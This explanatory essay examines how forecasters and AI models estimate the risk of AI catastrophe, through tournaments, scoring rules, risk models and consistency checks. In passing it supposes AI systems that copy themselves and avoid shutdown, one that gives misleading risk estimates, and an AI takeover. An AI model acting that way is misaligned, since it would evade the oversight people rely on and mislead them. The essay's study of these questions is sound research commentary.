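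The evidence so far shows that the format matters a great deal, but not which format is best. In the public survey, the median probability given for extinction caused by AI was 2% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower, when they answered in odds. But the researchers also gave the odds group examples, such as the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, which may have drawn people towards tiny numbers. A reader proposed separating the two effects by asking one group for percentages with examples of tiny probabilities and another for odds with everyday examples.

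An employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but superforecasters can still disagree widely about tiny probabilities. In the institute's 2022 tournament, their highest estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times their lowest.

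Morris describes plans to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. This matters for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as the larger. Pinsent replies that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% than the other way round. If so, this policy would raise estimates that are already too high.

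### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on various risks. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons as they discussed them with teams. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for catastrophes caused by AI:

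| Outcome | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's figures for all causes together, which include nuclear war and disease. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

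Forecasters in the tournament estimated total extinction risk separately, so we can compare it with the sum of the estimates for individual causes. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Hill's search planners showed the opposite pattern. The superforecasters may have taken unknown dangers seriously, or many of them may have written 1% because it is a round number. Also, medians for individual causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, and the disease figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. For catastrophe, where the probabilities are larger, the individual causes add up to about 8%, compared with 9.05% for the total.

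Tournaments normally pay people whose forecasts turn out to be accurate. This doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because forecasters won't want to wait that long and nobody could collect if extinction happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback on accuracy as one reason ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly. For questions about years after 2030, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring instead. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. The hope is that trying to predict what other careful forecasters will conclude makes people think carefully about the question themselves.

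But a person can also score well by knowing what others believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. Someone who privately expects a 30% chance of extinction can still predict correctly that superforecasters will say 0.4%. In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with high reciprocal accuracy are also more accurate on short-range questions, which would be a reason to trust the lower figures. However, the superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

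The tournament also offered money for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format. One said that replies to written comments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements. Half of the experts dropped out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), so many of the people the discussion was meant to influence had left before the end.

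### Does assuming powerful AI close the gap?

The experts and superforecasters might have disagreed only because they expected powerful AI to arrive at different times. A survey after the tournament asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with their earlier 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadruples their estimate. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

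That conclusion is doubtful, because the later question asked for the probability of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it. The new medians of 1% and 6% are exactly what superforecasters and experts in the tournament had given for extinction from all causes. Many respondents may have assumed that the question was about AI, but the wording alone could explain the increase. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters'. When the deadline moved to 2200, the estimates were 3% and 7%, so the experts' figure was only a little over twice as high.

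The two groups also agreed fairly well about how to divide resources among existential risks. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters thought the risk from AI was low, but their choice makes sense if they believed that it receives too little attention. When they divided a hypothetical $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, their final answers gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI.

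### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive kind of discussion called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

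According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a very long-lasting collapse) fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. The institute doubts that misunderstanding explains the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

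One reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out an important point, which the concerned group had listed first in its own summary, that "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". Soares's list of requirements for survival expresses the same idea. The groups may therefore have disagreed partly about whether survival or extinction depends on a long list of conditions.

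According to the institute itself, the sceptics started from the expectation that the world would change slowly, as it usually does, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Another reader suggested that the concerned group may not rely on long arguments in general. People who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the historical record.

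### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in most other AI abilities, though often debated, were weaker cruxes.

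Good cruxes are rare, and the 5% needs careful reading, as an invented example shows. Suppose the concerned group gives a 60% chance that testers find these abilities, and the sceptics give 10%.

| What testers find | Concerned estimate | Sceptical estimate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points | 167 |
| Dangerous abilities | 24% | 0.75% | 23.3 points | 32 |
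| No dangerous abilities | 14% | 0.05% | 14.0 points | 280 |

If the testers find dangerous abilities, the sceptics' estimate rises about sixfold, but the gap in percentage points still grows because the concerned group's estimate rises by four points. The ratio between the two estimates shrinks a lot. If the testers find none, the percentage-point gap shrinks and the ratio grows. The percentage-point gap therefore depends almost entirely on the concerned group and barely reflects even large proportional changes among the sceptics.

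The example also depends on the groups predicting different results. A consistent forecaster cannot expect, on average, to raise or lower their own estimate, since they would then have reason to change it now. If both groups gave the finding the same probability, each group's average estimate after the test would equal its present one, and the average difference between the groups would stay the same. The 2022 tournament had this problem. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about existential risk, so the answers would do little to show which group was right.

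The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems harmfully seeking power. Both groups thought it would be very informative to learn whether their peers changed their minds.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

The two groups agreed most when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

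Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics expected many less common tasks to still need people, or thought AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm.

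The 1,000-year question changed the outcome as well as the horizon, so the answers don't show whether the groups disagree mostly about timing. If the sceptics' 30% reflected the same danger every year, it would imply about a 2.7% chance before 2100, but they gave existential catastrophe by then only 0.12%. So they must expect most of the danger to come later, or most of the bad outcomes to fall short of extinction or collapse, or both. A question about extinction alone over 1,000 years would help to separate these explanations. Even if timing explains most of the disagreement, it remains large for decisions about AI in the next few decades, because a danger expected in 2450 leaves much more time to prepare.

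### Trees of conditional questions

Finding one good crux doesn't tell forecasters what to ask once they know its answer. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that its cruxes are probably correlated, and that it doesn't know how people would react to several answers at once. Conditional trees deal with both problems. The institute's AI Conditional Trees project uses experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk.

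Ruth's 5% estimate can illustrate how one might work. She considers three questions about what will happen by 2030 and says how each answer would change her estimate. The last column shows the average size of the change, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is.

| Question | Chance of yes | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will testers find an AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown? | 30% | 12% | 2% | 4.2 points |
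| Will AI raise world output by a tenth? | 50% | 6% | 4% | 1 point |
| Will an AI attack kill a million people? | 0.1% | 50% | 4.95% | 0.1 points |

Ruth puts the first question at the top of her tree. A yes to the third would have by far the largest effect, but she is almost certain that the answer will be no, though such a question may still be worth watching as a warning sign. Under each answer to the first question, she looks for the next most informative question. If testers do find such an AI, she might ask whether developers can reliably correct its behaviour. If they don't, it may be more useful to ask whether AI helps amateurs to make a virus.

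Each later probability assumes the answers above it, so the tree accounts for correlations between questions. The chance of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it, and the ends form a partition. If Ruth multiplies her estimate at each end by the chance of reaching it and adds up the results, she should get 5% again. If she gets 9%, she has found another conflict to resolve. The tree still relies on her predictions about how she will react to news, and people may not change their minds as much as they expect. One way to check would be to ask for new long-run forecasts after the short-run answers are known, which Morris describes plans to do with tournament participants.

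### From scenarios to risk models

A tree like Ruth's organises one person's beliefs about a distant outcome. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take a more detailed approach to nearer risks, mainly AI-assisted cyberattacks over the next year. They turn each scenario into a model with four main quantities:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

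Suppose that without AI there are 20 criminal groups, each making 5 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the numbers to 30 groups, 8 attempts, 3% and $12 million, the expected damage is about $86 million a year. The total more than quadruples, although no single quantity rises by more than 60%. A test that measured only whether AI improves the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

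The method first estimates the risk without AI, using historical data where possible. It then links the risk model to benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. For example, experts might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with an AI that can solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so that a new AI system's score can be converted into a risk estimate.

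Murray and colleagues collect these numbers with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first make estimates alone, so that nobody follows the most confident person. They then discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the researchers combine the revised estimates. For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence by making the experts consider how wrong they might be.

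A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the damage each time. All the values in a run come from the same expert, whereas *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* mixed different people's answers. The result is a range of possible damage with probabilities attached, instead of a single product.

The researchers also checked whether an expert reviewer was paying attention by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they gave him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and his field has plenty of data. He might have found it much harder to spot a false probability for an AI escaping human control.

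### What the models leave out

Splitting a scenario into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can also make the overall estimate less accurate. An expert who knows how often a government's hackers get into networks can use that to estimate whether they will succeed, but may forget a method of entry when asked about each one separately. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they judge the same step, so their combined estimates describe an attack none of them had in mind.

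Their models have no residual either. Engineers often add a "leak" term for causes that a model omits. If two independent methods of entry have a 10% and a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 28%, and a 5% leak term raises it to 31.6%. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, although they accept that they haven't included every path. They also selected a few scenarios from about 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and favoured those with historical precedents. Precedents are a reasonable guide to cybercrime in the next twelve months, but a model of human extinction can't rely on them.

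The experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is serious enough to act on, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. The experts also doubted that more detail would help when there is little data, because precise-looking results can depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

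Adding detail to a model also makes correlations harder to handle. A model with 5 quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with 10 quantities has 45. Most models treat the quantities as independent, though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

People who can supply the numbers are also hard to find. Few experts understand both AI and a subject such as biological weapons, and a single model in Murray and colleagues' method can take them up to a month of part-time work. Superforecasters might replace some of them, but it is unclear how well they would judge, for example, how much an AI helps with one step of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its answers were consistent with one another and close to those of one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues note that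 asking AI systems to estimate the risks of AI is circular, especially if a more capable system might have reasons to give misleading answers.

Researchers can test some parts of a model, though nobody can check the whole model against past AI catastrophes. In an uplift study, they compare how well novices do at a difficult task with and without access to an AI system. If forecasters built a model on the assumption that AI doubles the novices' success rate, and the study finds no difference, they need to correct the model. Such a study can't reveal a route to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

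## Can a forecaster's calibration show whose estimate is right?

In the eight-week collaboration, the worried group's median estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out which was closer. But people like them have also made thousands of forecasts about nearer events, which researchers can check. If one side had a much better record, that might be a reason to believe it about extinction too.

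### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same forecast scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better.

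Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes that an event has probability q but states p, their expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the probability the forecaster states, and it is smallest when p equals q. Without the squaring, the rule would reward dishonesty. Someone who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, and could minimize it by saying 0%.

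The Brier score measures more than calibration. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every day. Another says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. The second forecaster scores better because they can distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely, an ability called resolution.

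The two rules score very small probabilities differently. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. Anyone who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

### How much evidence small probabilities need

Suppose a forecaster gives each of several independent events a 10% chance, and none of them happens. By the usual convention, a statistician rejects the 10% estimate if it implies that such a result was less than 5% likely. That takes 29 events, because 0.9<sup>28</sup> is 5.2% and 0.9<sup>29</sup> is 4.7%. Rejecting a smaller probability takes far more events.

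| Stated probability | Independent questions without an event needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.12% | 2,495 |

Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is only one question. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the worried group 80%. The outcome would favour the sceptics' forecast by 99.88 ÷ 80, or about 1.25 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would then give the sceptics' forecast a 56% chance of being the better one. Even if the true probability of catastrophe were 20%, the sceptics would have an 80% chance of getting the better score.

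A catastrophe would favour the worried group by 167 to 1, but few people, if any, would be left to update.

Short deadlines help only a little in showing whose estimate is right. In November 2026 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year, and near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). A year without a takeover would favour the view that a takeover is impossible over his estimate by only 1.11 to 1. Three years without one would favour that view by about 2 to 1, but only if the companies had taken no such steps, because the 50% estimate assumes they don't.

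The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think track records cannot expose people who overestimate rare risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who knows it too but never says less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G would require around a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

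These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck in which questions each gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough, because about five of the events would happen while G's forecasts implied ten. A tournament could include that many such questions, so overestimation of rare risks can sometimes be detected.

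A tournament to test forecasters' calibration would still have to be about events other than AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is no reason to believe this. A thousand questions about rare floods and bankruptcies would show who handles small probabilities well, but not who understands AI.

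### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. Several were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
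|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than a safe century would give the sceptics. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent. A single mistake, expecting slow progress in language models, could explain all four, so the real ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

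This is evidence about who understood the speed of AI progress, and someone can misjudge that speed but still be right that AI is fairly safe. But judging by LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress, speed also affects the risk, so a sceptic whose low estimate depended on AI improving slowly should have raised that estimate by now.

On climate technology, the experts lost their advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

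Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Their success is a poor guide to forecasting catastrophes, because a method that always predicts no change will be right about catastrophes until the first one happens.

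The institute also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters were more accurate in the short run. This weakens the case for preferring the lower estimates of participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts.

With 38 questions, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. The next large group of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1.

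### When a condition comes true early

Some forecasts of harm assume that AI has reached a certain ability, and researchers can check whether it has. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% at baseline. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

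The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then gave human teams the test for comparison and found that models had already passed that level by July 2025, when the study came out.

The mistake about timing matters because it carries over into any overall estimate. Suppose an expert had given the new abilities a 10% chance of arriving by 2028. That expert's overall risk for the year would have been 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1.5%, or 0.42%. On learning that models already have the abilities, the expert should move to 1.5%, more than three times as high, without changing any opinion about how dangerous they are. (The 1.5% assumed several abilities at once, so passing one test justifies only part of that increase.)

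Nobody can test the 1.5% forecast soon, because rejecting it would take 199 independent years without such an epidemic. The forecast can still help people choose precautions, since the experts' median fell to 0.4% when they assumed that companies add safeguards to their models and that the law requires screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

### Asking the AI models

AI systems now make catastrophe forecasts too. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, the project Harford described in his column. According to *AIRO* (2026), the models make new forecasts every week, after searching the web and choosing their own sources. The published figure is the median of the answers from four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

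According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median probability on 10 September that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford's figure of under 5% by 2050 presumably comes from another week. LEAP's experts had given 2% by 2050 in answer to a similar question.

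The models' estimates seem to imply that the danger will grow quickly. If the risk is 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030, it averages about 0.14% a year over the remaining three years or so, fourteen times the first-year risk. The estimates also depend on AI progress. The estimates for 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a level of AI ability six months later that it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded.

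For 2050, the four answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two answers must both have been at least 4.5%, which puts Opus 5 well below the rest. The three similar answers are weaker evidence than they would be from three independent people, because all four models come from either OpenAI or Anthropic, learned from much the same text, and can use web search to find what human forecasters have published.

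The Forecasting Research Institute's main reason for taking these forecasts seriously is ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems predict real events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model was still behind the superforecasters in October 2025. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the test uses data series such as share prices, and the other half uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

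Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and that many "market" questions are about things like football goals or July temperatures. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters.

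Copying is a problem for the human scores as well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they were shown. Of those with enough answered questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably did better. Repeating the price would therefore have been a very good strategy on the market questions. Forecasters estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 have no similarly useful market price to copy.

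More recent evidence suggests that the models have caught up, or nearly so. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points a question that summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) why he now thinks they are close.

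This parity is a good reason to consult AI models about next month's inflation or next year's elections. It is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2050 are accurate, because the superforecasters' own record is weak evidence of accuracy that far ahead. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe of the same size a 2.13% chance by 2100, about a sixth of AIRO's 12.3%. Some of the difference may come from four years of AI progress, but forecasters who are equally good at short-range questions can evidently still disagree widely about this one.

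### A check that needs no waiting

Coherence is easier to test than accuracy, because an incoherent set of forecasts is wrong whatever happens. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) asked AI models logically related questions and looked for contradictions, such as giving both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. The researchers used ten kinds of check, including whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% and whether conditional probabilities multiply correctly.

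They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives an event probability a and gives its opposite probability b, the measure is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The measure is zero when the probabilities a and b add up to 100%. It is 0.0025 if they are 50% and 45%, and 0.0093 if they are 5% and 90%. Both pairs fall five percentage points short of 100%, but the measure is nearly four times as large for the second pair because five points is a large error relative to a probability of 5%. This makes the measure well suited to forecasts of catastrophe.

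Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy on questions with known answers. The more consistent models generally had better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.85 for one measure of consistency on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.49 for the betting measure on questions drawn from news articles. For some individual checks, such as the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9.

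Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts a model's answers to related questions until they no longer contradict each other. The adjusted answers passed the consistency checks the system had trained on, but did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Probably a good understanding of events makes a forecaster both consistent and accurate, and adjusting the numbers afterwards doesn't supply that understanding.

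The study used models from 2024 and questions that resolved within a few months. The researchers have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the relationship holds over several years.

Even a strong relationship couldn't show which of the published estimates of AI risk is right, because very different estimates can all be coherent. AIRO's forecasts pass the simplest checks for coherence. At each deadline, the median for an AI catastrophe is below the median for a catastrophe from any cause (6% against 8.5% by 2050), and later deadlines have higher probabilities. The superforecasters' much lower medians from 2022 pass the same checks.

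### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with evidence from similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of success. They would accept an estimate of asteroid risk, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out from them how often large ones occur, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI there are no similar events and no such theory, and a forecaster's record on elections or benchmarks doesn't substitute for either.

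They also make a point about legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, for instance, disadvantages people who would benefit from them and owes those people an explanation. "Experts say 10%" is a poor explanation if the experts can't explain the 10%. This seems right, and it applies equally to a government that dismisses the danger because superforecasters said 0.38%.

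The argument that scoring rules inflate estimates is weaker. According to this argument, the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so severely that a forecaster with only a rough range should choose its higher end. But under a proper scoring rule, the best answer is the average of the range, weighted by how likely each value seems. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, which is not inflated.

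The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government values the loss from a catastrophe, however crudely, at £10 trillion. The precaution is worth its cost if

risk × 0.1 × £10,000 billion > £1 billion,

which means a risk above 0.1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions. Anyone who ranks AI above aliens for that purpose has already made a rough comparison of probabilities.

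The calculation also shows when the disagreement between forecasters matters. The sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% are both above the 0.1% threshold, so both groups should support this precaution. If it cost £10 billion, the threshold would be 1% and they would disagree about whether to take it.

The reply shows that a decision has a threshold, but it gives no reason to trust anyone's estimate of which side of the threshold the risk is on. A government may also reject a precaution because it is unfair or restricts people's freedom too much, and in that case the refusal implies nothing definite about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that officials make rough judgements of likelihood and still object when someone presents one to the public as a measurement.

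As in military planning, people can prepare for an AI catastrophe without agreeing on its probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mainly about when AGI will arrive, points out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how probable it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Calling a scenario plausible is itself a rough judgement of probability, but planners can often agree on that when they would never agree on a percentage.

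Sarma and colleagues also note that officials learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking for forecasts under different policies instead. The biosecurity experts gave forecasts of this kind, 1.5% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, and a health ministry could use the difference even if it doubted both figures.
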